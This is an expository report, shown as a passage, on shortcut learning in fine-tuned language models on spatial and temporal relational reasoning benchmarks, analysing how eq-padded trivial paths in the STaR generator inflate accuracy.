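# Shortcut Learning in Fine-Tuned Language Models on Relational Reasoning Tasks

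## Relational composition, fine-tuning and what counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to solve their training problems by a rule that their designers didn't intend and that fails on other problems. It affects image classifiers as well as language models. A relational reasoning problem gives a few facts about how things are related (the garden touches the house, the house lies inside the estate), and the task is to work out the relation between a pair that the facts leave out. These problems are convenient for studying shortcuts because researchers know the intended rule exactly, a computer can generate thousands of problems and check every answer, and the problems can grow to almost any size. A language model trained on small problems may do fairly well on larger ones, but it is hard to find out whether it used the intended rule.

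### Composing relations along a path

An uncle by blood is the brother of a parent. If Tom is Mary's brother and Mary is Sam's parent, then Tom is Sam's uncle, even if no one has written that down. "Brother of" and "parent of" are binary relations, meaning that each holds between two people in a fixed order. Composition joins two relations through the person they share, here Mary.

A set of such facts forms a graph in which each person is a node and each fact is an arrow labelled with the relation. Asking how Tom is related to Sam means asking for the label of a missing arrow. We can find that label by taking a path of arrows from Tom to Sam and combining its labels, two at a time, until one remains.

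The order in which links are collapsed can matter. Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning with Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, give a chain of six links: a person's father, his father, that man's brother, the brother's daughter, her brother, and his mother. Collapsing from the left reduces the first four links to a cousin of the person's father, a relation that a model may never have seen in training. Collapsing the last five links first gives an aunt of the father, so the whole chain reduces to a great-aunt. Both orders are valid, but the second uses more familiar relations.

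In family puzzles of this kind (the benchmark CLUTRR is the best-known collection), each composition yields one relation, and a single path is enough to give the answer. Logicians call rules with one conclusion Horn rules. In spatial and temporal puzzles, a composition can leave several relations possible, so finding the answer may require combining information from more than one path.

### Eight relations between regions

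The Region Connection Calculus, in the version known as RCC-8, describes how two regions lie relative to each other with eight relations:

| Relation | How region a lies to region b | From b to a |
|---|---|---|
| dc | apart, with no point in common | dc |
| ec | touching at the boundary, with no shared interior | ec |
| po | overlapping, neither inside the other | po |
| tpp | a is inside b and touches b's boundary | tppi |
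| ntpp | a is inside b, clear of the boundary | ntppi |
| tppi | b is inside a and touches a's boundary | tpp |
| ntppi | b is inside a, clear of the boundary | ntpp |
| eq | a and b are the same region | eq |

Exactly one of the eight relations holds between any two regions, which makes them the base relations of the calculus. A reasoner can therefore prove one relation by ruling out the other seven. Many calculi share this design. In *A Survey of Qualitative Spatial and Temporal Calculi*, Dylla, Lee and colleagues (2016) illustrate it with the simplest one, which has only "before", "equal" and "after" for points on a line. If x is before y and y is before z, then x is before z, but if y is after z, any of the three relations may hold between x and z.

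RCC-8 has the same two kinds of case. If a is ntpp of b and b is ntpp of c, then a must be ntpp of c. If a touches b (ec) and b overlaps c (po), the relation between a and c can be dc, ec, po, tpp or ntpp. A rule that leaves several relations possible is called disjunctive. The composition table lists the rule for every ordered pair of relations.

Most entries in the table allow more than one relation. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025), the main study discussed below, prints the 49 entries that do not involve eq. Only 12 of them fix a single relation, which is always dc, ntpp or ntppi, and three allow every relation. The remaining 15 entries involve eq and need no looking up, because composing any relation with eq leaves it unchanged. For example, if a and b are the same region, then whatever holds between b and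 c also holds between a and c.

General-purpose language models still make mistakes on single compositions, even these easy ones. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) described the relations of nine calculi in words and asked 32 models to work out every composition from those descriptions, without a table to consult. It also asked two other kinds of question. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 and run with high reasoning effort, did best, answering about 92% of the 1,806 questions correctly. Only five model configurations made no mistakes on compositions with the identity relation, the counterpart of eq in each calculus.

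### Combining several paths

If most compositions leave several relations open, one path will often fail to settle the answer. A second path can help by eliminating what the first one left. Khalid and colleagues work through a small example with four facts:

- ec(a, b) and ntpp(b, c), a path from a to c through b
- po(a, d) and ec(d, c), a path from a to c through d

On the first path, a touches b, and b lies in the interior of c. The point of contact is therefore also in the interior of c, so a must extend into c, which excludes dc and ec. a also cannot contain or equal c, because it would then contain b, which it only touches. That leaves po, tpp and ntpp.

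On the second path, a overlaps d, and d only touches c. Part of a therefore lies inside d and outside c, so a cannot be inside c or equal to it. The possible relations between a and c are then dc, ec, po, tppi and ntppi.

Only po is on both lists, so a and c partially overlap. Neither path alone would have been enough to show this. A different second path can give the same answer. In a variant that Khalid and Schockaert use, the facts tppi(a, d) and po(d, c) leave po, tppi and ntppi, and po is again the only relation that the first path also allows.

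Longer paths also require taking a union. Suppose that c is disconnected (dc) from a further region e, and that only the path through b is available. After two links, the relation between a and c could be po, tpp or ntpp, and each of these has to be composed with dc separately. The table gives dc, ec, po, tppi and ntppi for po, but only dc for tpp and for ntpp. Any of the three might be the true relation, so the result is the union of these sets, which contains five relations. Uncertainty often grows along a path, as it does here from three possibilities to five.

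Let r ∘ s be the table entry for r followed by s. A path with labels r₁, …, rₖ starts with the set S₁ = {r₁}, and each further link gives Sᵢ₊₁, the union of r ∘ rᵢ₊₁ over all r in Sᵢ. The answer is the intersection of the final sets of all the paths.

This is a restricted form of the algebraic closure algorithm. The full algorithm keeps a set of possible relations for every pair of entities in the graph, including pairs that are not queried. A pair with a stated fact starts with that one relation (or its reverse), and every other pair starts with all eight. The algorithm then takes each pair (e, f) and each third entity g, composes the set for (e, g) with the set for (g, f), and removes from the set for (e, f) any relation the composition does not allow. It stops when no set shrinks further.

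Reasoning with arbitrary disjunctive rules is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large problems. RCC-8 is easier when each given fact names a single relation, because algebraic closure then finds everything that follows, in time that grows with the cube of the number of entities. The problems in this report are easier still. They come from STaR, a benchmark that Khalid and Schockaert built so that the paths between the two queried entities always suffice to answer the query. According to Khalid and colleagues, the work grows linearly with the number of entities, so intractability does not explain a model's failure on these problems.

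The difficulty of a STaR problem depends on k, the length of each path, and b, the number of paths between the two queried entities. Increasing k adds compositions and unions, while increasing b adds sets to intersect. When b = 1, no intersection is needed.

The other half of STaR is about time and uses Allen's interval algebra (IA), which has thirteen base relations between time intervals. These are equality and six relations (before, meets, overlaps, starts, during and finishes) that each have a reverse. The procedure is the same, but the composition table is larger.

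### Fine-tuning, and tests on larger problems

A language model first learns from a very large body of general text. Supervised fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training on one task. The trainer supplies inputs paired with correct answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the average loss over these examples. The loss for each example is −log p(answer | input), which falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Khalid and colleagues used low-rank adapters, a variant that needs less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them.

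Their training set held 57,600 problems for RCC-8 and 93,400 for IA. Each input includes the composition table, a list of the graph's edges with their labels, and the pair of nodes in question. Each answer is a single integer that stands for a relation. One of the IA examples has three paths of two links each from node 0 to node 4. The first (meets, then after) allows five relations between the two nodes, the second (contains, then finished by) allows only "contains", and the third (contains, then overlapped by) allows three. The correct answer is therefore 16, the code for "contains". The example doesn't show the intermediate sets of relations or which path was useful. The loss depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't distinguish between different ways of reaching 16.

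Random guessing scores 12.5% on RCC-8, which has eight possible answers, and about 7.7% on IA, which has thirteen. Khalid and colleagues chose their RCC-8 test problems so that each relation is the correct answer equally often, so a model that always gives the same relation also scores 12.5%. A score well above chance shows that the model has learned something, though possibly much less than the rule.

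What a score means depends on where the test problems come from. An in-distribution test uses fresh problems from the same source as the training problems, with the same range of sizes and the same habits of construction. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses problems that differ in some systematic way. In STaR the difference is size. The training problems have one to three paths, and the test problems have up to four paths and lengths from 2 to 10. (The paper's main text gives training lengths of 2 to 4, its summary of the data only 2 and 3. On either reading, most test lengths are new to the model.)

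These tasks test systematic generalization, the ability to solve new and larger problems by recombining rules learned from small ones. This is a fair test because a path of ten links uses the same composition table as a path of two, so someone who can compose and intersect relations needs more steps for the longer path but no new knowledge.

### What counts as a shortcut

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which uses it to group failures that various fields had described under different names. The paper classifies decision rules by which data they work on. Many rules do not fit the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails on out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, where the intended rule still works.

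Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these pictures perfectly: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures that kept the arrangement, but no better than chance on pictures that did not. The researchers stress that the network could not have learned from the training data which rule was intended.

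Here, a shortcut is a decision rule that gives right answers on the training distribution but is not the intended rule and fails when the distribution changes. Other papers use the word differently. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a definition by Steinmann and colleagues that limits shortcuts to decisions based on a spurious correlation. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), "shortcut reasoning" means reaching the answer through a hint in the prompt or a loophole in the grading while writing out a plausible derivation. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) separates factual shortcuts, which go from question to answer without the intermediate step, from structural heuristics, such as treating every arithmetic operation as if the order of the numbers didn't matter.

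Steinmann's definition would exclude the main example here, the trivial path. This is a chain from the first entity to the second that consists of eq links and at most one other relation, which is then the answer. For example, the path eq, eq, ntppi proves that the answer is ntppi. Because eq never changes the relation it is composed with, such a proof holds however long the chain is and however many other paths the graph contains. The network that sorted stars from moons by position had no such proof, since position has no bearing on what a star is.

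*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes the common intuition that a spurious correlation is a feature that is useful in the training data but unreliable in general, and notes that people seldom define the term formally. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) offer a definition based on two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it and has a different label would produce the label in question. They define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency.

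Their examples come from text classification. A famous director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive verdict, which stays the same if the name is swapped. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction, which disappears without it, but it is far from sufficient. Both features count as spurious under this definition, although a competent reader must ignore the director's name and needs the "not".

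The trivial path fits neither description. It is fully sufficient, so its spuriousness is zero, provided the experimenter adjusts the other paths when adding it so that the graph doesn't contradict itself. In general it is not necessary, since ntppi can also follow from two ntppi links with no eq. A model that relies on it alone must guess or fall back on some weaker cue when a problem has no trivial path. It counts as a shortcut, even though each inference it licenses is correct, because the whole decision rule (use a trivial path if there is one, otherwise guess) is not the composition table. A reasoner that knows the table may also use trivial paths to save work, and is then not taking a shortcut in this sense.

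The two kinds of shortcut produce different errors. If a spurious cue no longer predicts the answer, a model that relies on it fails wherever the cue appears and may do worse than chance. A model that relies on trivial paths can still solve every problem that has one, even problems much larger than those it was trained on, but do little better than chance on the rest. Its overall score then depends largely on the proportion of test problems that contain a trivial path.

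## How the trivial path gets into the training and test problems

The STaR generator produces trivial paths in RCC-8 problems because it grows long chains from short ones, and for five of the eight relations, the composition table allows a link to be expanded into a longer path only by adding eq links. Such paths would be very rare if the labels were random. A chain of nine links, each with a label drawn at random from the eight relations, would contain at most one link other than eq about once in two million tries.

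### The rule as an algorithm

The trivial path rule is a search through the graph that keeps a record of at most one relation:

1. Start at the source entity with an empty record.
2. Follow any eq link without changing the record. Follow a link with another label only if the record is empty, and then write that label into it.
3. If the search reaches the target entity, answer with the recorded relation, or with eq if the record is still empty.
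4. If the search cannot reach the target, give no answer.

The rule never requires keeping track of several possible relations. If a problem has more than one trivial path, all of those paths give the same answer.

Khalid and colleagues print a sample prompt whose question has three paths from node 0 to node 4. Two of them read eq, ntppi, and the third reads tppi, ntppi. Applying the rule to either path with an eq link gives ntppi. The third path also gives ntppi, but only by looking up tppi ∘ ntppi. The correct output is the code 64 either way, so it does not show whether a model looked up the composition. The prompt has room for five worked examples, and the two that the paper prints (eq, ntppi and eq, eq, ec) are also trivial paths.

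A problem of about the same size can be out of the rule's reach. Suppose that there are two paths from a to c:

- tppi, tppi, which leaves {tppi, ntppi}
- tppi, tpp, which leaves {po, eq, tpp, tppi}

The answer is tppi, the only relation in both sets. Each path has two links, and neither link is eq, so the search stops before it reaches c. Solving this problem takes two look-ups in the table and an intersection.

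### How STaR builds a problem

A usable problem has to meet two conditions. Its paths must not contradict each other, and together they must leave exactly one relation. Random graphs seldom meet both, so Khalid and Schockaert assemble each problem from small pieces whose compositions they have already computed. To make a problem with b paths of length k, their program goes through these steps:

1. Sample 100,000 short paths, with two to four links each, and compute the set of relations that each one allows.
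2. Choose b of these paths whose sets have exactly one relation in common. Together they form the base graph, and the common relation is the answer.
3. Pick a link on a path that is still too short, and replace it with a sampled path that composes to exactly that link's relation.
4. As an alternative to step 3, replace the link with a subgraph, which is another small base graph.
5. Repeat the replacements until every path has length k.

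A separate algorithm then checks that the paths do not conflict. (The paper's own version of step 5 says to repeat "steps 2 and 3", but the replacements are its steps 3 and 4.)

For example, the base path dc, ntppi gives dc. Step 3 can replace the ntppi link with tppi, ntppi, because those two compose only to ntppi. The path becomes dc, tppi, ntppi and still gives dc. The replacement must compose to exactly the old relation. If it also allowed other relations, it would carry less information than the link it replaced, and the answer might no longer follow.

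This is a sensible way to get large problems with known answers, but it treats a problem as a set of paths. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) criticises this simplification in existing benchmarks of relational reasoning.

### Why five relations can grow only by padding

The argument in this part does not come from either STaR paper, but anyone can check it against the composition table. These are the 12 entries without eq that fix a single relation:

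| Result | Compositions that give it and nothing else |
|---|---|
| dc | dc ∘ tppi, dc ∘ ntppi, ec ∘ ntppi, tpp ∘ dc, ntpp ∘ dc, ntpp ∘ ec |
| ntpp | tpp ∘ ntpp, ntpp ∘ tpp, ntpp ∘ ntpp |
| ntppi | tppi ∘ ntppi, ntppi ∘ tppi, ntppi ∘ ntppi |

The relations ec, po, tpp, tppi and eq are missing from the left-hand column. Suppose step 3 picks a link labelled ec and must replace it with a longer path that composes to exactly ec. Any eq links in that path change nothing, so we can ignore them. If two or more other links remain, the procedure composes the last one with every relation that the earlier links leave possible, and the union of the results must be {ec}. Each composition would therefore have to give ec alone, and the table has no such entry. (The earlier links cannot have left eq as the only possibility either, because no entry gives eq alone.) So the replacement contains just one link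 other than eq, and that link is ec.

The same reasoning applies to po, tpp and tppi. An eq link can only turn into a chain of eq links. Step 3 can therefore turn ec into (eq, ec) or (eq, eq, ec, eq), but never into a path that requires nontrivial composition. Links labeled dc, ntpp or ntppi can expand into such paths. For example, ntppi can become (tppi, tppi, ntppi).

For problems with one path, step 2 must find a single short path that leaves exactly one relation. If the answer is ec, po, tpp, tppi or eq, this path is trivial by the argument above, and step 3 can only pad it with more eq links. For example, a one-path problem with ten links and the answer po consists of nine eq links and one po link, unless it contains a subgraph.

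Since the eight answers are equally common in the RCC-8 tests, at least five eighths of one-path problems without subgraphs contain a trivial path, regardless of their length. A model that uses the rule and otherwise guesses among dc, ntpp and ntppi would get at least 75% of these problems right on average.

It can even get all of them right with a little more bookkeeping. When a one-path problem without subgraphs has no trivial path, the following rule always works:

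- If the path contains a dc or ec link, the answer is dc.
- Otherwise, if it contains a tppi or ntppi link, the answer is ntppi.
- Otherwise, the answer is ntpp.

This works because step 2 has already removed every path that leaves several relations open. For the remaining paths, checking which labels occur is enough to find the answer. When a problem has more than one path, no single path has to settle the answer, so the rule can fail. The path ec, ntpp, from the earlier example in which a and c turned out to overlap, contains an ec link, so the rule would answer dc, which that path rules out. If a model has trained on one-path problems, a high score on one-path tests is therefore weak evidence that it applies the composition table.

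### Why eq always needs a chain of eq links

When there are several paths, the answers ec, po, tpp and tppi no longer require a trivial path, as the problem with the answer tppi showed. The answer eq still requires one. Khalid and colleagues state this as a fact about the calculus, and the table confirms it.

Seven of the 49 entries without eq links allow eq as a result. Each composes a relation with its own reverse:

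- dc ∘ dc, ec ∘ ec and po ∘ po
- tpp ∘ tppi and tppi ∘ tpp
- ntpp ∘ ntppi and ntppi ∘ ntpp

All seven entries also contain po, tpp and tppi. The smallest is tppi ∘ tpp, which contains those three and eq. So if a path has two or more links other than eq and leaves eq possible, it leaves po, tpp and tppi possible too. Intersecting such paths never removes those three. A path with exactly one link other than eq is a trivial path with a different answer, so it rules eq out. The result can be {eq} only if there is a path made entirely of eq links.

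Intuitively, a region's relations to other regions do not determine its exact outline. If the facts allow a and c to be the same region, they also allow a to be slightly larger or smaller than c.

Leaving eq links out of STaR would limit the benchmark considerably. Eq could never be the answer, and one-path problems could only have the answers dc, ntpp and ntppi. Step 3 would also have no way to lengthen a link with any other label. Cohn and Blackwell (2024) did leave out eq when they tested models on single compositions in *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?*, because they thought compositions with eq "should be trivial".

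### How common trivial paths are with two paths

A two-path problem must contain a trivial path only when the answer is eq, but step 2 still makes trivial paths more likely in other problems. A trivial path determines the answer on its own, so the second path can be any that does not contradict it. The choice of second path is much more restricted when the two paths determine the answer only in combination.

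For the smallest problems, we can count the combinations. There are 64 ways to label a path of two links. Assume that all of them are equally likely, and that the generator picks the two paths independently. The share of problems with a trivial path is then as follows:

| Correct answer | One path | Two paths |
|---|---|---|
| eq | 100% | 100% |
| tpp or tppi | 100% | 94% |
| ec | 100% | 93% |
| po | 100% | 44% |
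| ntpp or ntppi | 40% | 43% |
| dc | 25% | 28% |
| Average over the eight relations | 76% | 67% |

For tppi, 94 ordered pairs of paths leave it as the only possible answer, and 88 of them include a trivial path (eq, tppi or tppi, eq). The other six all include the path tppi, tppi, because it is the only non-trivial path that allows tppi but excludes po. Only three other non-trivial paths can be paired with it to exclude ntppi and leave tppi. By contrast, many pairs of paths leave po as the only possible answer without using eq.

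The figures for tpp and tppi are the same because reversing every path in a problem turns one into the other. The same is true of ntpp and ntppi. The generator therefore would not make a model do better on tppi than on tpp.

These shares do not hold exactly for larger problems, since base graphs can also have paths with three or four links. With random labels, about 23% of two-link paths are trivial, but only 4% of three-link paths and 0.7% of four-link paths. During lengthening, a trivial path stays trivial through every use of step 3 if its answer is ec, po, tpp, tppi or eq. If its answer is dc, ntpp or ntppi, it may become non-trivial, as when eq, ntppi becomes eq, tppi, ntppi. Step 3 never makes a non-trivial path trivial, because each non-eq link leaves at least one non-eq link in its place.

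Padding also affects problems that have no trivial path. In the two-path problem with the answer tppi, every link has the label tppi or tpp. Step 3 can stretch each path to ten links only by adding eight eq links, and skipping those leaves the original problem. The nominal length k can therefore greatly overstate how much composition a problem requires. Cohn and Blackwell point to a similar flaw in StepGame, an older benchmark about the directions between objects, where a problem rated at ten steps may take fewer.

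### What subgraphs change

Step 4 can remove a trivial path. Suppose the generator expands the path eq, tppi by replacing its tppi link with the two-path problem from above. The answer is still tppi, but now no route from source to target is trivial. Problems that contain subgraphs may therefore lack a trivial path when the answer is ec, po, tpp or tppi. When the answer is eq, a trivial path always remains, because a subgraph that replaces an eq link must itself have the answer eq and so contains a chain of eq links.

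It is hard to tell how many test problems this affects. According to Khalid and Schockaert, a subgraph can have at most half as many paths as the problem, rounded down, which would rule out subgraphs when b = 1. But a figure in their paper shows a one-path test problem with k = 6 that contains two subgraphs. The training problems are simpler and have fixed layouts, and the paper describes embedded subgraphs only for the test problems. The result about one-path problems should therefore hold throughout the training data and in an unknown part of the test data.

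Subgraphs can also make a trivial path harder to spot. Khalid and colleagues reproduce a model's written reasoning about a graph with 31 links. The graph is a series of bundles with three, five, five and two parallel routes, plus a single link between the last two bundles. This makes 150 routes from source to target, each nine links long. If one of them is trivial, the search algorithm finds it quickly because it never has to list whole routes, but a reasoner that writes out one route after another may well miss it.

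### Why time intervals are different

Leaving out compositions with "equals", 72 of the interval algebra's 144 compositions give a single relation, compared with 12 of 49 in RCC-8. The results of those 72 include all twelve relations other than "equals". For example, if x starts y and y starts z, then x starts z. If x meets y (x ends exactly when y begins) and y starts z, then x meets z. Step 3 can therefore lengthen any link except "equals" without padding, and one-path problems can have any of the twelve answers without a trivial path.

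Some of these answers still come with an obvious cue. The only entry that gives "starts" alone is the composition of "starts" with itself. A one-path problem with the answer "starts" and no subgraphs therefore contains only "starts" and "equals" links. A model can solve it by checking which labels occur, as in the one-path problems about regions.

A single path gives the answer "equals" only if every link on it is "equals", as in RCC-8, but two paths together can give it without any "equals" links. If x and y both meet a, they end at the same moment, so the relation between them is "finishes", "finished by" or "equals". If b also meets both x and y, they begin at the same moment, so the relation is "starts", "started by" or "equals". Only "equals" is in both sets, so x and y are the same interval.

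## What fine-tuned models score on larger problems

A benchmark can contain many trivial paths without any model using them. The main evidence on what models do comes from a fine-tuning experiment by Khalid and colleagues, in which the test problems are larger than the training problems. Their paper is inconsistent about whether training paths had at most three links or four, but their conference poster and the description published with the dataset, *Systematic, Multipath, disjunctive Spatio-Temporal Reasoning (STaR) benchmark*, both give four.

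### What the prompt contains

Each prompt begins with a key that assigns a number to every relation. For RCC-8 the numbers are powers of two, from 1 for dc to 128 for eq. The composition table comes next, written in these numbers, followed by the graph and the question. For example, the table entry (1, 2): [1, 2, 4, 8, 16] means that dc followed by ec allows dc, ec, po, tpp and ntpp. Khalid and colleagues also tried text labels in place of numbers, but the small models then scored very low and often ignored the required answer format.

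The prompt includes the composition table, so a model only has to look up entries, take unions and intersect the results. Khalid and Schockaert had given their own models the harder task of learning the table from examples, and their graph network still solved nearly every problem.

The task is harder than it looks in one respect, because both the untuned and the fine-tuned models answer with only an integer. They must compose the relations internally, without writing down which relations remain after each link.

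The prompts also contain errors, at least as the paper prints them. Composing dc with dc allows all eight relations, but the RCC-8 prompt has an empty list there, which a reader could take to mean that no relation is possible. The interval algebra prompt labels its table "the composition table of RCC-8", mentions eight base relations instead of thirteen, and has 1028 where the pattern requires 1024. Such errors could confuse a model that sees the prompt for the first time. Training on thousands of similar prompts can teach a model to ignore them, which may account for some of the benefit of fine-tuning.

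### Models and training

Khalid and colleagues fine-tuned six openly available models from 2024:

- Qwen2.5 from Alibaba, with 7 and 14 billion parameters
- Llama-3 from Meta, with 8 billion
- Gemma-2 from Google, with 9 and 27 billion
- Phi-4 from Microsoft, with 14 billion

They also prompted two larger models, Llama-3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (72 billion), without further training. It is not entirely clear whether they also fine-tuned these two. The paper's overview of models marks fine-tuning as not applicable to them, but its appendix gives fine-tuning settings for large models, and a preprint version, *Benchmarking Systematic Relational Reasoning with Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025), describes how the fine-tuned Llama-3.3 performed.

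The researchers quantized the models for fine-tuning, storing each weight in four bits so that the models would fit on workstation graphics cards. This makes the weights less precise. They did not quantize the small and medium models when testing them with prompting instead of fine-tuning, so the tuned and untuned versions of these models differ in precision as well as training. Quantization normally lowers scores, however, so it is unlikely to explain why the tuned versions did better.

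Khalid and colleagues trained every model with the same recipe, using a learning rate of 0.0002 and one pass through the data. They stopped after one pass because more training hardly reduced the loss on validation problems. They report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between runs.

It is also uncertain how much of the training set was used for fine-tuning. The main text describes using all of it, but the appendix mentions a "maximum step size of 60" in both the preprint and the published version. "Step size" usually means the learning rate, which the appendix gives separately, so the phrase may mean that training stopped after 60 updates of the weights.

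Each update combined four batches of problems, so 60 updates would use 240 batches. Covering all 57,600 RCC-8 problems would require 240 problems per batch, each with a full composition table in its prompt, which is hard to fit on a workstation GPU. With a more ordinary batch of eight, a model would see 1,920 problems, or about 3% of the set. The experiment would then show what models learn from a short period of training, but little about what they could learn from the whole set.

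Later studies have not settled this because they do not repeat the fine-tuning. Most either test existing models, as Cohn and Blackwell did, or introduce new benchmarks, as Das and colleagues did. No fine-tuning results on STaR for newer models seem to have appeared by late 2026, so the scores below describe models that are two years old.

### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Without examples in the prompt, all the models scored close to chance on RCC-8 problems with more than two paths or more than four links per path. They did somewhat better on simpler problems. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored best overall. On one-path problems with five or more links, its scores were clearly above chance but still very weak.

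Adding five solved examples to the prompt changed little. Scores were well above chance only for paths of two or three links. Several smaller models, including Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4, improved noticeably on one-path problems, though. They may have learned to skip eq links, since both examples printed in the paper can be solved that way and trivial paths are most common in one-path problems. The paper does not test this explanation.

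Fine-tuning helped much more. Both small Qwen models and the larger Gemma model clearly did best, and Llama-3 was among the weakest. Qwen2.5-7B did better than Phi-4, which has twice as many parameters, so larger models did not always do better. The results for time intervals followed broadly the same pattern.

Khalid and colleagues plot these scores as curves without printing the values, but their breakdown by relation gives exact totals for one problem size, two paths of nine links each. At that size, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B answered 46 of 100 RCC-8 problems and 62 of 100 interval problems correctly. (The caption gives a sample of 50, but the counts add up to 100 for both.) Random guessing would get about 12 or 13 of the RCC-8 problems and about 8 of the interval problems right. These paths are more than twice as long as any in training, so the model learned something that carries over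 to larger problems.

### How a shortcut produces above-chance accuracy

A score of 46% might suggest that a model has learned the rule and applies it unreliably. But a model can also get this score without ever composing two relations other than eq. Suppose that a share p of the test problems contain a trivial path, that the model solves all of these, and that it picks one of the eight relations at random for every other problem. Its expected accuracy is then

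accuracy = p + (1 − p)/8

If a test has 80 problems and p = 0.4, 32 of them have a trivial path, and the model gets all 32 right. It guesses on the other 48 and gets six right, for a total of 38 out of 80, or 47.5%. If p = 0.7, the model solves 56 problems by the shortcut and guesses three of the remaining 24 correctly, for a total of 59, or about 74%.

The formula can also be solved for p. An accuracy of 46% gives p = (8 × 0.46 − 1)/7, or about 0.38, so Qwen2.5-14B could have reached its RCC-8 score by finding a trivial path in about 38% of the problems and guessing on the rest. For time intervals, which have thirteen possible answers, its score of 62% corresponds to finding a shortcut in about 59% of the problems, though these shortcuts need not all involve "equals" links.

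The formula assumes blind guessing, but a model can do better. A problem without a trivial path never has the answer eq, and when there are two short paths, its answer is rarely ec, tpp or tppi. If we count the smallest two-path problems as in the previous section and weight the eight answers equally, always answering dc would be right for about 27% of the problems without a trivial path. A model that learned to answer dc for these problems could reach 46% while finding trivial paths in only about a quarter of the problems.

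### Flat accuracy from two to four paths

A single score doesn't show whether a model uses shortcuts or applies the rule unreliably. How the score changes as problems get harder is more informative. After fine-tuning, accuracy was about the same for problems with two, three and four paths, even though the training set had none with four. Khalid and colleagues found this surprising and took it as a sign that the models were using a shortcut.

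If a model applied the rule unreliably, additional paths should lower its score. Suppose it gets each composition right 95% of the time. A path of nine links requires eight compositions, so two paths require 16, three require 24 and four require 32. If a single mistake always makes the answer wrong, accuracy is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, with two paths, 29% with three and 19% with four. The real decline would be less steep, because some mistakes only add a relation that another path rules out, but it should still be easy to see.

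Accuracy does fall with difficulty in a later test of reasoning about time. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,200 interval algebra problems at six levels of difficulty. The difficulty score rises with the number of events and the difficulty of handling the relations between them. Accuracy fell almost linearly as difficulty rose, with a correlation of about −0.96. These models were not fine-tuned on the task, so they had no chance to learn shortcuts from a fine-tuning dataset.

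For a model that relies on trivial paths, an additional path matters only if it changes how many problems contain one. We can check this by extending the count of two-link paths in the previous section to three and four paths, again assuming that all labelings are equally likely and that the generator picks paths independently:

| Number of paths | Problems with a trivial path | Accuracy with random guesses on the rest |
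|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 79% |
| 2 | 67% | 71% |
| 3 | 65% | 70% |
| 4 | 65% | 70% |

The share hardly changes as the number of paths rises from two to four, because two effects nearly cancel out. With more paths, it is more likely that one of them is trivial, which raises the share for the answer dc from 28% to 34%. But it is also more likely that non-trivial paths together determine the answer, which lowers the share for po from 44% to 32%.

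The larger test problems contain fewer trivial paths than this. Lengthening a path can make it non-trivial if its answer is dc, ntpp or ntppi. Even if this happened to every such path, the shares would still be nearly equal, at 53%, 50% and 49% for two, three and four paths. Longer starting paths and embedded subgraphs would lower the shares further, by an unknown amount. The count therefore can't predict Qwen2.5-14B's score of 46%, but it does show why a model that uses the shortcut would do about equally well with two, three or four paths.

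In their preprint, Khalid and colleagues explained the flat accuracy by saying that the models reliably predict some of the simplest relations, and gave the chain of eq links as an example. The published version extends this explanation to chains with one other relation and calls the method the trivial path heuristic.

The flatness of the curves is less certain than it may look, because each point for a fine-tuned model is based on only 50 problems. At an accuracy of 46%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points for a single point and about 20 for the difference between two points, so comparing two and four paths at one path length could easily miss a real decline. Averaging over all nine path lengths gives 450 problems for each number of paths and reduces the margin for a difference to about 7 points. A margin that size would be enough to detect the steep decline in the example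 above, but not a small one.

Accuracy could also stay flat for other reasons. A model might, for example, compose one path correctly, ignore the others and choose among the relations that remain. It would be using the composition table, but additional paths would not affect its accuracy much. The most direct check would be to compare a model's accuracy on problems with and without a trivial path. Khalid and colleagues report that comparison only for reasoning models. For the fine-tuned models, they looked at which relations those models predicted correctly.

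## Reading accuracy relation by relation

Khalid and colleagues broke down results by correct answer for two models, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which they prompted without fine-tuning. These breakdowns show whether a model does moderately well on every relation, or perfectly on some and badly on the rest. Both cover problems with two paths of nine links.

### Precision, recall and F1

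Suppose a test has 12 problems, and dc, po and eq are each the correct answer to four of them. A model gives these answers:

| Correct answer | Answered dc | Answered po | Answered eq |
|---|---|---|---|
| dc | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| po | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| eq | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. The model is right on 8 of the 12 problems, so its accuracy is 67%.

Recall is the share of problems with a given correct answer that the model gets right. The model got three of the four dc problems right, so its recall for dc is 0.75. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a given answer that are correct. The model answered dc six times and was right three times, so its precision for dc is 0.50.

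F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 for dc is 0.60. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't get a high F1 by overusing a label. If the model had answered dc on all 12 problems, its recall for dc would be 1.00, but its precision would be only 0.33 and its F1 would be 0.50.

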